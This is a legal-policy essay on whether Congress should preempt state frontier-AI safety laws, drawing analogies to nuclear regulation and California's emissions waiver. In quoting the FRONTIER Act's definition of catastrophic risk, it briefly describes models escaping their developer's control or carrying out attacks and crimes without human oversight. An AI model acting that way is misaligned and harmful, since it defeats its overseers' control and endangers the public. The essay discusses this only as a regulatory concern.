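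President Trump tried another approach in an executive order of December 11, 2025. It told the Attorney General to create a task force to sue states over their AI laws and told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous. States with laws on the list risked losing some federal broadband money. The order also asked the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission to look for ways to override state rules.

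An order like this cannot preempt state law by itself. The Supremacy Clause covers only the Constitution, federal laws and treaties, so a president needs one of these to displace a state law. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a memorandum from President George W. Bush could not override Texas's limits on repeated challenges to a criminal conviction, even though he issued it to carry out an international court's judgment. Federal agencies can preempt state law through regulations, but only within the powers Congress has given them. The task force can ask a judge to rule that a state law burdens interstate commerce or conflicts with an existing federal statute.

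The order also called for a legislative proposal, which the White House released in March 2026. As Biometric Update reports in *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the proposal asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and replace them with a light national standard. It would bar states from regulating AI development, because the White House considered it "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety, as well as control over data center zoning and their own use of AI in policing and schools.

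By June the administration was more worried about the models themselves. In April, Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. A new executive order at the start of June created a voluntary program in which developers share frontier models with the government before release. According to Bullock, the National Security Agency leads the program and evaluates the models' offensive cyber capabilities.

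On June 12 the administration went well beyond voluntary review and used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos. In practice, the company had to withdraw Fable 5 from the public entirely. Bullock takes no position on whether the danger justified the restriction, but he objects that officials had to improvise with powers designed for other purposes and gave the company no due process.

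Federal demands have grown since then. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force, a task force on superintelligent AI, has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. It also says that one Senate bill, by requiring federal approval before release, would in effect formalize what the administration already does. Developers may therefore face considerable federal pressure before Congress passes any frontier law, but that pressure does not relieve them of their duties under state law.

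### Preemption in the two House bills

The first detailed federal text came in June from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, would put much of the state framework into federal law and add regular audits by licensed private companies. It would also require serious incidents to be reported within 15 days, as in California.

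In return, section 121 would bar states from having or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model." Development here means what a developer does before deployment, including setting training objectives, training and fine-tuning the model, and deciding whether it meets the safety thresholds for release. The ban and the audit requirement would both end after three years unless Congress renewed them.

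The draft's savings clauses preserve laws of general applicability, state common-law remedies, and state rules on anything that happens once a model is deployed. The draft also preserves the enforcement powers it would give state attorneys general.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes an explanatory document from Trahan's office, which says that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized." The bill does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. The document also says that the draft would displace a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarks. How many more state laws the draft would affect is disputed, partly because its phrase "specifically regulating" appears in no existing preemption statute.

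After seven weeks of comments, the sponsors narrowed the preemption and put the frontier provisions into a separate bill, according to Capitol Releases. Obernolte introduced that bill, H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23 with five original cosponsors, including Trahan (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) preempts by subject instead of by stage of development. Section 9 names three subjects, all tied to catastrophic risk:

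- what developers disclose about their models, tests and safety practices;
- audits and other checks by outsiders;
- reports to governments about safety incidents.

On these subjects, no state could adopt or enforce a requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers." Section 9 does not define "new," so older state laws could survive. The sponsors evidently intend otherwise, because the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the clause is aimed at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315.

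The savings clauses cover general laws that do not target AI developers, the protection of minors, and a state's own purchase and use of AI. States could also regulate the companies and people who use AI systems, as long as they imposed no duties on developers concerning a model's training, evaluation or release. Section 9 has no expiry date, which makes the bill harsher toward the states than the June draft in that respect, although the bill is narrower in scope.

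The two texts also differ on injury suits. The June draft preempts any "law or regulation" and expressly preserves common-law remedies. The FRONTIER Act's ban extends to any "other requirement," a phrase that usually covers injury suits, and section 9 does not mention the common law. An ordinary negligence claim might well survive because negligence law is general and does not target AI developers. A claim that a developer negligently failed to disclose a test result would be more likely to be preempted, because disclosure is one of the three preempted subjects.

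#### Whose rules, and who would enforce them

The FRONTIER Act is in some ways stricter than California's SB 53. If a thief copied the weights of a developer's newest model and nobody was hurt, SB 53 would not require the developer to report it. The June draft would give the developer 15 days after learning of the theft to tell the federal government, and the FRONTIER Act would give it 72 hours.

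But the bill would exempt some companies that the state laws treat as large developers. To count as a large developer under the bill, a company would have to spend at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and have more than $50 million in revenue. A company with high revenue and a small AI budget would therefore not have to publish a framework. Large developers would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own framework. A licensed organization would also assess whether the safeguards are adequate, but only at companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

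State attorneys general could choose to receive incident reports and could sue to enforce the bill's transparency and reporting rules, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation for each day it continues. However, they would be enforcing federal standards, and federal suits would take priority over theirs. If the US Attorney General sued a company first, no state could sue over the same violations while that case was pending. If a state sued first, a later federal suit would put the state's case on hold.

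### The Senate draft and the bills that keep state laws

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a third approach in September. Stan, relaying a Reuters report, wrote that the draft would let a company go to federal court if the government blocked its model. The negotiators had not published any text, so it was not known how far the draft would override state laws. They disagreed about who should run the safety tests, and Klobuchar wanted to require developers to work with government experts.

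That month a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged Senate leaders to make the federal rules a floor. On November 19, House Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which did so. In the announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs called the act "a floor – not a ceiling," and Maloy said it left room for "Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own."

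A discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act followed in early December. By then, according to Hashim and colleagues, there were two other bills that would not preempt stronger state laws: the MONITOR Act from Senator Adam Schiff of California and a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act, though Trahan says they are still talking. Hashim and colleagues call the absence of preemption "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable." The shift is mostly among Democrats, with Maloy the only Republican sponsor of any of the three bills. Obernolte's July bill still contains its preemption clause.

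The three bills differ more in what they would require of developers:

- **The MONITOR Act** would make developers obtain approval before releasing an advanced model.
- **The revised FRONTIER Act** has no binding federal safety standards.
- **The SAFE AI Act** would set such standards, place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone uses them, and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions.

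The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any of these bills it has not passed by then will expire and need to be reintroduced.

### What Anthropic has proposed

In October, *Politico* published a leaked draft of Anthropic's own bill, which the company had been circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is today.

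In November the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a more demanding list in the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2." He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the laboratories, and a government power to block risky training. He would also have developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. These last two proposals would control development directly, and state disclosure laws contain nothing like them.

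### What CAISI could compel

CAISI, the Commerce Department's center for testing AI models, has no binding power over developers. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes technical standards and does not regulate. Companies give CAISI access to their models by agreement, and it cannot demand access or delay a release. The government's action against Fable 5 in June relied on export controls, a separate Commerce Department power.

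The Great American AI Act would establish CAISI in statute, give it $100 million a year and move it out of the standards institute. CAISI would write the rules for audits, license the auditors and revoke the licenses of those that failed. It could also order an extra audit after an incident. It would have weaker powers over developers, and much of its own testing would still depend on public information or on what companies volunteered. Bullock points out that developers could be penalized for failing to hire an auditor, but might not have to do anything if the auditor found their safeguards inadequate.

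The July version of the FRONTIER Act gives the main regulatory powers to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and the sponsors' summary does not mention CAISI. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, with a reach no state agency currently has. The Secretary of Commerce could order a developer to stop training, releasing or internally using a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, renewable only on new findings. The developer could ask for a hearing, where the government would have to justify the order. Violating an order could bring penalties of up to $10 million a day.

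These orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The government probably could not use export controls instead if courts saw that risk as its real reason for acting.

CAISI would gain the most from the SAFE AI Act. It could limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities or the resources that go into developing them. It could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency orders would take effect almost immediately, but most of the bill's other measures would not take effect for 18 months.

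## Applying the nuclear division to frontier AI

Like the nuclear division, the preemption proposals would have the federal government control safety at the source while states keep their other powers, though no pending bill copies that division outright. Whether this approach suits frontier AI depends first on how closely an AI model resembles a reactor.

### Hazard, regulator and veto

Because radiation can be measured, anyone with the right instruments and records could check whether Indian Point had stayed below the federal limit on public exposure. Judges could usually tell whether a state law affected radiation, even when they could not tell why legislators had passed it.

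Catastrophic AI risk, unlike radiation, has no unit of measurement. The FRONTIER Act, Obernolte's July bill, defines it by the ways a model might contribute to a catastrophe. The model might help someone build a biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapon by providing assistance that is not publicly available. It might, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it might escape the control of its developer or user. States have always punished murder, extortion and theft, so a federal field with these boundaries would overlap with ordinary state law far more than radiological safety does.

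The bill also defines adequate safety differently, because auditors of the largest developers would assess whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. In nuclear power, the NRC decides whether a reactor is safe enough, and the state decides whether its electricity is worth having. The FRONTIER Act would give both judgments to federally licensed auditors, leaving states without the role the Supreme Court protected in *Pacific Gas*.

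The federal regulators also differ greatly. The NRC licenses reactors and keeps inspectors at them, while CAISI depends on developers' cooperation. Under the June draft of the Great American AI Act, the Commerce Secretary would choose a CAISI director to oversee evaluations of American and competing systems, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

The July bill comes closer to resident inspection. The largest developers would have to give their licensed auditors access to unredacted records at any time, and an auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary. But these auditors would work for private firms. Victims of a catastrophe could sue them only for death or serious physical injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence of willful misconduct. The bill would also let officials raise the computing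 threshold that defines a frontier model but not lower it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, the law might not cover some of them.

Bullock treats the lack of federal capacity as a reason to start building it. He thinks AI could have very serious national security implications within ten years, possibly within two, and that only the federal government could then regulate it adequately. An agency cannot acquire the necessary expertise in a few months. He admits that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns, but thinks a legal framework would still be useful if the politics changed.

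That is a good argument for creating a federal regulator, but a much weaker one for displacing state rules before the regulator is ready. When Congress let private companies build reactors in 1954, it required a federal licence from the start. The Senate draft that Stan described, which includes a power to block unsafe models, would be closer to that requirement than a law based mainly on disclosure and audits.

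The largest difference is that refusing a data center does not protect a state from the models that companies would have trained there. The developer can train a model in Texas and offer it everywhere over the internet, and a criminal abroad can use it to attack a hospital in the state that refused. A state that refuses a reactor avoids most of its danger, though not all of it, since Massachusetts still had the Seabrook plant just across its border.

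A state could forbid companies to offer a frontier model to its residents, which might prevent some local misuse. The ban would not stop an attacker elsewhere and would do very little about an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Under the nuclear division, states gave up control of safety but could still avoid the hazard by refusing the plant on economic grounds. Under the same division for AI, states would lose their safety rules and keep a veto over buildings, which would not let them avoid the hazard.

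### Five state measures under the nuclear tests

Suppose Congress nevertheless gave the federal government exclusive control over catastrophic risk from frontier models, and courts applied the nuclear tests. Federal law would displace a state law if it regulated how companies build or run these models, if the state adopted it out of concern about catastrophic risk, or if it directly and substantially affected developers' decisions about that risk.

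California's requirement to publish a safety framework would fail immediately, because SB 53 is openly about catastrophic risk and large developers must follow the frameworks they publish. The requirement would fail even though each company writes its own framework, since federal law displaces even identical state rules in an occupied field. A faithful copy of the nuclear division would at least let California take part when a federal agency judged a model, as states can in reactor licensing.

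A pause on data centers would have a much better chance. Suppose Ohio stops approving grid connections for data centers above 100 megawatts for two years, after finding that new power lines are raising household bills. The pause would resemble California's moratorium on reactors, which the Supreme Court accepted as an economic measure. It might delay a training run or send it to another state, but it would not push the developer toward any particular safety decision.

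An Ohio pause on data centers could still fail in court if it covered only those that train frontier models. These do not raise electricity bills more than equally large data centers that stream video, so a court could reasonably doubt that bills were the reason for the pause, especially if legislators had talked about rogue AI in committee.

The nuclear cases offer less guidance on procurement. A state might let its agencies buy only AI models that have passed an outside safety test. The rule's purpose would plainly be safety, but a government buying for itself is acting as a customer. The Ninth Circuit let Los Angeles-area agencies choose cleaner vehicles in 2007 for that reason. In *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation*, Ball and Rozenshtein (2024) argued for strong federal control but proposed a similar exception, which would let a state require its agencies to buy only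 software that complied with the federal government's AI risk framework.

This exception has a limit. In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down a state's refusal to buy from companies that had repeatedly broken federal labor law, because the state was using its purchases to punish them. A rule about the models that a state's own agencies use would probably survive, but a boycott of any developer that sold an untested model to anyone would be much more vulnerable.

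The child-safety case is the hardest. Suppose a state forbids chatbots from encouraging self-harm in conversations with minors, and filters miss so many cases that developers have to retrain their models to comply. The state's purpose is unrelated to catastrophic risk, and the retraining may not affect a developer's decisions about weapons or cyberattacks. If the nuclear pattern had only the purpose and effect tests, the law would probably stand.

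But *Pacific Gas* also barred states from regulating how companies build and operate reactors, even for reasons unrelated to safety. A state law that specified how to train the model would break that rule. A law that banned only the harmful conversations would be harder to classify, because it regulates a result and lets the company choose the method. If the company could comply only by changing how it trains the model, judges would have to decide whether the law in effect regulates training.

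Suppose criminals use a model to shut down a hospital's computers, and patients die. Their families sue the developer for negligence, alleging that it ignored tests showing that the model could do this. Under *Silkwood*, the suit could probably proceed unless it conflicted with a federal rule or objective. But the Court relied there on a long record of Congress assuming that state injury suits would continue. Congress has no such record on AI, so a new statute should specify whether such suits can proceed.

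Ball and Rozenshtein would restrict such suits. They count many liability rules as regulation of the model itself, and they proposed limiting states to a rebuttable presumption that users are responsible for what they do with a model. They argued that nobody yet knew what safety standards were reasonable for a general-purpose model. That was a fair point in 2024, but it becomes less persuasive as developers publish their own frameworks, since a family could ask a jury to hold a company to its commitments. Proving causation would remain difficult, because an attack may leave no record of what the attacker asked the model to do.

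The two House bills would treat some of these measures differently from the nuclear tests:

| State measure | Nuclear tests | June draft | July FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53's safety frameworks | Preempted | Preempted | Preempted |
| Data center pause based on electricity cost | Stands | Stands | Stands |
| Safety test for models the state buys | Probably stands | Probably stands | Stands under a savings clause |
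| Child-safety law that forces retraining | Preempted if it dictates training; otherwise uncertain | Disputed | Probably stands under a savings clause |
| Negligence suit after an attack | Probably stands | Stands under a savings clause | Probably stands |

### Development and deployment

The June draft's line between developing a model and deploying it can be applied without asking why a state passed a law. Ball and Rozenshtein proposed a similar line in 2024.

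Ball and Rozenshtein distinguished rules about models, rules about particular uses (in schools or police departments, for example), and technology-neutral rules about conduct. They wanted Congress to preempt state rules about models, such as licences or mandatory safety standards. States could still differ on, for example, whether employers may use AI to screen job applicants. Ball and Rozenshtein conceded that the categories "bleed into" one another, so even a carefully targeted federal law would block some state rules on use and conduct.

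Car regulation is an intuitive example of this division, since the federal government sets safety standards for how manufacturers build cars and states decide how people may drive them. Ball and Rozenshtein made a related point about liability, that drivers who hit a pedestrian are responsible if they were distracted but usually not if their well-maintained brakes failed. The Center for Data Innovation's *Why Objections to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws Are Wrong* (2025) defended the division itself by comparison with bicycles, arguing that states make cyclists wear helmets but do not regulate bicycle design.

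The car comparison supports less preemption than it first appears to. The federal car safety statute displaces a state standard only where a federal standard covers the same aspect of a vehicle's performance. It also allows many injury suits, including the seatbelt suit that the Supreme Court let proceed in *Williamson*. If Congress followed that example for AI, a state could regulate any aspect of model safety that no federal standard covered. State traffic law also depends on the dangerous driver being in the state, where police can stop the car. A state has no comparable control over someone abroad who misuses a model.

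Dividing authority over frontier models by stage could also leave two governments regulating the same catastrophic risk, which the nuclear division was meant to prevent. The nuclear tests depend on whether a rule concerns safety, at every stage of a plant's life. Under a division by stage, a state could not require a developer to train a model to refuse questions about making a virus, but it might be able to require anyone offering the model to block the answers.

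By contrast, *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026), from the advocacy group ARI, grants that the division has some intuitive appeal but argues that it does not work because all the core safety work happens during development, when the developer controls the training data, fine-tuning and safety techniques. On this view, states would have authority only over a stage at which nobody can fix the model.

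That goes too far for models that a company runs on its own computers, because the company can still filter answers, watch for misuse and close accounts after release. It is much closer to the truth for open-weight models, since users can remove many safeguards once they have the weights. Models that a company never releases are also a serious problem. The June draft defines deployment as making a model available for others to use, copy or combine with software, so a developer could run a dangerous model internally for months without the state ever gaining authority over it.

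#### How sweeping is the June draft?

Bullock supports most of the draft's federal rules but thinks the preemption clause would make the draft harmful on balance. His argument depends on how courts would read the words "specifically regulating."

The phrase is narrower than "relating to," which would cover any law with a connection to AI. But Bullock thinks it is broader than the federal spam law's phrase "expressly regulates," which covers a state law only if its text names the forbidden subject. Courts would therefore probably consider what a law does in practice. His main example is a California ban on selling certain pork, which the Supreme Court struck down because it "functions as a command to slaughterhouses." By the same reasoning, courts would probably strike down a law that a chatbot company could obey only by retraining its model, even if the law's text mentioned only deployment.

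On this reading, Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly preempt a Texas law against developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material, a California law on disclosing training data, Colorado's SB 189 on automated decisions, and some California privacy rules. It might also preempt child-safety laws such as Idaho's. He would accept a federal system of audits, disclosure and incident reports that displaced only state laws on those subjects. He worries most that the draft would block future state laws. As models become more dangerous, states may want to pass laws in 2027, 2028 and 2029 that nobody would have voted for in 2026.

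Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, replied in *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* that Bullock had left out the word "model." Bullock repeatedly described the clause as covering "AI development," but the draft covers the development of AI *models*, which it defines as sets of learned parameter values. Only a few companies train frontier models, while an enormous number of businesses and hobbyists build products that use them. Many state laws call all these builders "developers," but under the federal draft most of their work comes after a model's deployment.

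Chilson also points to a savings clause that Bullock had called "somewhat opaque." The clause preserves state laws on activities "occurring upon or after the deployment" of a model, including laws on products that incorporate one. Texas's law bars its attorney general from seeking civil penalties over a system that has not been deployed. Idaho's law regulates companies that offer chatbots to the public, which can comply by using filters, warnings, parental controls and human review. It also says that a model's developer is not liable when another company's chatbot violates the law. Colorado's law mainly concerns tools for making decisions about people, so Chilson doubts that the draft would preempt all of it.

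Chilson accepts that the clause would probably cover the three frontier laws, parts of California's training-data law and some of its privacy rules. He also agrees that courts would reject clever wording. But he doubts that a law about chatbots "specifically" regulates model development just because a company has to change its model to comply.

Chilson has the better argument about existing laws. Texas and Idaho are poor examples for Bullock, and the savings clause is clearer than he allowed. But Chilson's contrast between a few frontier laboratories and countless software builders understates how much the preemption clause covers, because it applies to any AI model, regardless of size. A company that trains a small model to rank job applicants is developing an AI model, and so is a company that fine-tunes somebody else's. State rules on how those companies choose training data could be preempted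 even though nobody thinks of their products as frontier AI.

Neither argument settles whether the draft would preempt a future law that a company could satisfy only by retraining. It probably would under Bullock's functional reading, but probably not under Chilson's, which emphasizes the word "specifically." The sponsors largely avoided the problem in July by naming three subjects and expressly preserving laws that protect minors. That version is much closer to the exchange Bullock said he could accept, although its preemption would not expire after three years.

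### Leaving data centers to the states

The nuclear division fits data centers better than it fits AI models. States can evaluate the need for a data center, its cost and its site, as they do for a reactor, without judging the safety of any model trained there.

David Beier, a former domestic policy adviser to Vice President Al Gore, proposes a similar division in *A New State and Federal Compact for Artificial Intelligence*, published in The Regulatory Review. Washington would take the lead on national security, cybersecurity, and chemical and biological weapons. States would keep their authority over the electricity, water and other local effects of data centers, and over injury and fraud suits. Beier notes that state utility commissions and environmental agencies have decades of experience with these matters, and credits Virginia's regulators with helping make the state a data center hub.

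Beier accepts that Congress could replace laws like SB 53 with similar federal rules, but considers the state laws a good start in the meantime. He and the White House disagree about much, including whether industry should write its own standards. But Biometric Update reported that the administration's March proposal would also leave zoning for AI infrastructure to state law, so zoning should be a relatively easy part of a compromise.

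The boundary would still produce disputes. Beier puts the security of the electrical grid and water systems under federal control, but a large data center can affect both the grid's reliability and household bills. A state that wanted to slow AI could also cite electricity costs as an acceptable reason, much as Vermont tried to use energy policy against its reactor.

Such a pretext would usually matter less than in nuclear power, because a utility needs plants that can supply its own customers, while a developer can often train a model in another state. One state's refusal is therefore more likely to move a project than stop it. If most of the states with spare electricity refused at once, the effect on national AI policy would be much larger, and Congress would have to decide whether to accept it. In *Pacific Gas*, the Supreme Court likewise left it to Congress to decide whether to accept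 the effect of state refusals on national nuclear policy.

### Could states run federal AI audits?

Congress could also divide the work as the Agreement State program does, by setting the rules for AI audits and letting a state run them once a federal agency had approved the state's program.

Under nuclear law, the federal government lets states regulate only the smaller hazards, such as radioactive materials in hospitals. The licensed users of these materials are scattered across the country, so local inspectors are useful. Frontier AI developers, by contrast, are few and sell nationally. An Illinois inspector would have no advantage in examining a developer in San Francisco, and dozens of state programs would compete for the same scarce experts.

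Delegation could also make auditors less strict. Bullock already expects companies to look for lenient auditors under Illinois's law. If each state could license auditors for the whole country, auditors might look for the most lenient state. Federal minimum standards could reduce this danger, but a federal agency would need enough staff to check the state programs. Ball and Rozenshtein also object that state officials lack access to classified intelligence, which an auditor may need to judge whether a model could help a foreign government or build a weapon.

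California is the most plausible exception because so many frontier AI companies are there. It could check routine matters, such as whether a company had followed its published framework, while federal officials tested for weapons capabilities. Washington might do better to delegate to other states the oversight of the many hospitals, employers and local governments that use AI, since these are more like the businesses that Agreement States inspect now.

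Enforcement is easier to share. State attorneys general could help enforce the FRONTIER Act, partly on referrals from auditors, without building a licensing program or proving they had enough staff. But they would receive redacted audit reports, while the Under Secretary and the US Attorney General could demand the full versions. A state that thought a company had hidden too much could ask the Under Secretary to review the redactions within 30 days.

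This is weaker than an Agreement State's authority because the state would only be an additional enforcer of federal rules. It would still provide some protection against a federal administration that neglected enforcement, as long as that administration had not filed its own suit. Nuclear law has no equivalent arrangement for reactors.

### Nuclear weapons information

Nuclear law may apply directly to one narrow kind of AI risk, not just by analogy. Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI “Born Secret”?* that the Atomic Energy Act may already prevent states from regulating what AI models reveal about nuclear weapons.

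The Atomic Energy Act treats certain information, called restricted data, as secret from the moment it exists, even if a private person works it out without seeing any government documents. People who communicate restricted data can go to prison if they intend to injure the United States or have reason to believe the data will be used to do so. The Attorney General can also ask a court to stop someone who is about to violate the Act.

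The leading case began in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article by Howard Morland, based on interviews and public sources, explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The government argued that the article was dangerous because it combined concepts that nobody had previously disclosed together, and a federal judge temporarily blocked publication. A language model could similarly assemble scattered facts into a workable design. Zhang and Henderson think a developer would very likely be liable for such an output.

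If a company keeps its model's weights private and filters what users see, perhaps only a dangerous answer would be restricted data. The weights themselves might be restricted data if they are published and anyone can extract the dangerous information from them. A developer's own warnings could also help the government show that the developer had reason to expect harm.

The prediction about liability is too strong. In *The Progressive* case, one trial judge issued only a preliminary order, and the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. No higher court decided whether the order was constitutional. A developer that had tried to block weapons questions would also have a stronger defense than a magazine that deliberately published a bomb design.

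On preemption, they argue that the federal government may have exclusive authority over nuclear information because the Act "does not contain a savings clause." That premise is wrong for the Act as a whole, since subsection (k) and section 271 both preserve state powers.

Those clauses do not defeat the conclusion. Section 271 concerns electricity, not weapons information. Subsection (k) limits only its own section, and the secrecy rules are elsewhere in the Act. A missing savings clause would not by itself establish field preemption. The better argument is that nuclear weapons secrets are an overwhelmingly federal concern and that Congress created a detailed system for controlling them. A state law that decided which bomb designs a model may reveal would probably be preempted for that reason.

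Very little state AI law does that. Zhang and Henderson's example was SB 1047, the California bill vetoed in 2024, which would have made developers liable for some mass-casualty harms. Even under that bill, *Silkwood* suggests that a damages claim might survive preemption where a direct regulation would not. The frontier laws that states have since passed require companies to explain how they handle catastrophic risks. California lets companies withhold details to protect national security or comply with federal law, so they can obey the state without revealing weapons secrets.

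The Act's definition of restricted data also limits the argument. It covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of materials such as plutonium and enriched uranium, and the use of those materials to produce energy. It does not cover biological weapons, chemical weapons or cyberattacks. A court that found the Act displaced the nuclear part of a state AI law could leave the rest in force.

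The FRONTIER Act could complicate the federal government's use of these powers. Its emergency orders would replace any other federal power to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk, including help with a nuclear weapon, unless another statute expressly referred to the section on those orders. Prosecutors who asked a court to block a model under the Atomic Energy Act would have to argue that they were protecting restricted data and that catastrophic risk was not a substantial part of their reason.

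## Applying the emissions waiver to frontier AI

The emissions waiver is a compromise between exclusive federal control and fifty sets of state rules. One state may set stricter standards, and the others may copy them. Obernolte's FRONTIER Act has no such exception for states. Frazier's *A Framework to Govern AI Innovation* (2025) contains the most detailed published scheme for an AI waiver, including a model bill, the UNITE-AI Act. For three years, the bill would preempt state rules on training and distributing AI models, but any state could ask the Commerce Department for temporary permission to enforce such a rule.

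### Which state would lead

In 1967 California could claim special treatment because it had regulated car exhaust before anyone else and had the worst smog. It could make the first claim again for frontier AI, because SB 53 came before the other frontier laws. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* describes New York's law as a replica and mentions similar bills in Michigan, Massachusetts and Illinois.

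Congress could again choose the leader by limiting eligibility to states that had enacted a frontier law by a cutoff date. With a cutoff of October 1, 2025, California would be the only leader. With a cutoff of January 1, 2026, New York would also qualify, and developers could face two sets of state rules as well as the federal one.

The second claim does not apply to catastrophic AI risk. Smog collects over Los Angeles, but an engineered virus or an attack on hospital computers could hurt people in Ohio just as easily. Catastrophic AI risk is more like greenhouse gases, for which EPA refused a waiver in 2008 because it did not consider the problem distinctively Californian. If Congress copied the requirement of "compelling and extraordinary conditions," a hostile official could refuse every AI waiver for the same reason. Drafters would do better to rely on Congress's other purpose in 1967,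 which was to have one state test rules for the rest of the country.

California also has a claim to regulate AI that it lacked with cars, because much of the industry is there. The think tank ITIF used this fact to argue against state regulation, warning in *California’s Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts* (2024) that the vetoed SB 1047 would hinder development in the state where much of the country's frontier work takes place. But because the companies are nearby, California's officials can also easily reach them and recruit people who understand the technology.

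California would have different incentives in regulating AI than it had in regulating cars. Most of the car industry's jobs were elsewhere, so the state could impose costs on companies that employed few of its voters. With AI, it would be regulating its own employers and taxpayers. That might make it more careful about costs, or so lenient that its rules would not be worth copying.

Frazier's bill avoids choosing one state to lead by letting every state apply. This fits his testimony to Congress, which stressed that states are equal sovereigns. However, the D.C. Circuit's 2024 ruling on California's waiver suggests that Congress may favor one state when it regulates commerce. Letting every state apply also gives up the limit on the number of different rules, which was the waiver's main attraction for carmakers.

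The bill also requires a state's approach to be innovative or well reasoned, and says that it should not "simply duplicate efforts underway elsewhere." Section 177 of the Clean Air Act, by contrast, requires states that adopt California's emissions standards to copy them exactly. New York could therefore have trouble getting a waiver for an AI law much like California's, even though a copy would be the easiest second law for developers to follow.

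### Who would grant the waiver

Under the UNITE-AI Act, the Commerce Secretary would decide on waiver requests through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in consultation with CAISI. The public would have about 30 days to comment, and a decision should follow within 90 days unless NIST had good cause to extend the deadline. EPA has taken as long as three years to decide on a vehicle emissions waiver.

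EPA writes the federal car standards, so it can compare California's with its own. Frazier's bill contains no federal safety standards for frontier models and gives NIST no power over developers beyond granting waivers. NIST officials would instead judge whether a law's benefits to the state's residents justified the burden it placed on AI innovation elsewhere.

The bill would allow a waiver only after a finding that the state met all five criteria, so any serious doubt would count against the state, whereas for cars the burden of proof is on the waiver's opponents.

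A state would also have to describe a "distinct local problem or interest" and certify that it had written the law to limit effects outside its borders. A rule on how schools use AI could meet these conditions, but it would not need a waiver because the bill already leaves the use of AI to the states. A rule meant to prevent a pandemic could hardly meet them. For catastrophic risk, then, the bill would have almost the same effect as three years of preemption with no waiver.

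*The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would create an official better placed to do EPA's job. The new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, and could compare a state's requirements with them. However, the Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary, and a Secretary hostile to state regulation could choose someone who shared that view.

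### An invented comparison

Suppose Congress adds a California waiver to a federal law resembling the FRONTIER Act and copies the Clean Air Act's test. Under that test, California must determine that its rules, in the aggregate, protect the public at least as well as the federal ones. Both sets of rules below are invented, except for the federal deadlines, which come from the real bill.

| | Federal rule | California rule |
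|---|---|---|
| Reporting a safety incident | Within 72 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Outside audits | Every six months, by an auditor the developer chooses | Once a year, by an auditor the state assigns |
| Releasing a new model | No waiting period, but the Commerce Secretary can halt a release in an emergency | No release to Californians until 30 days after the state receives outside test results |

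The incident deadlines are easy to compare if both governments define an incident the same way, since 24 hours is stricter than 72. But if California keeps SB 53's definition, which leaves out thefts of model weights that hurt nobody, the state would get some reports sooner and others not at all. Officials would then have to decide whether the faster reports made up for the missing ones.

Audits are harder. The federal rule requires more of them, but California's auditors might be tougher, given Bullock's worry about auditors whom developers choose.

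A simple calculation shows what officials would need to know. Suppose a serious flaw appears at a random time, and every audit has the same chance *p* of finding it, whatever happened in earlier audits. With audits every *T* months, the flaw exists for an average of *T*/2 months before the first audit. On average, it then takes another 1/*p* − 1 audits to find it. The average time to discovery is therefore:

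*T*/2 + *T*(1/*p* − 1) = *T*(1/*p* − 1/2)

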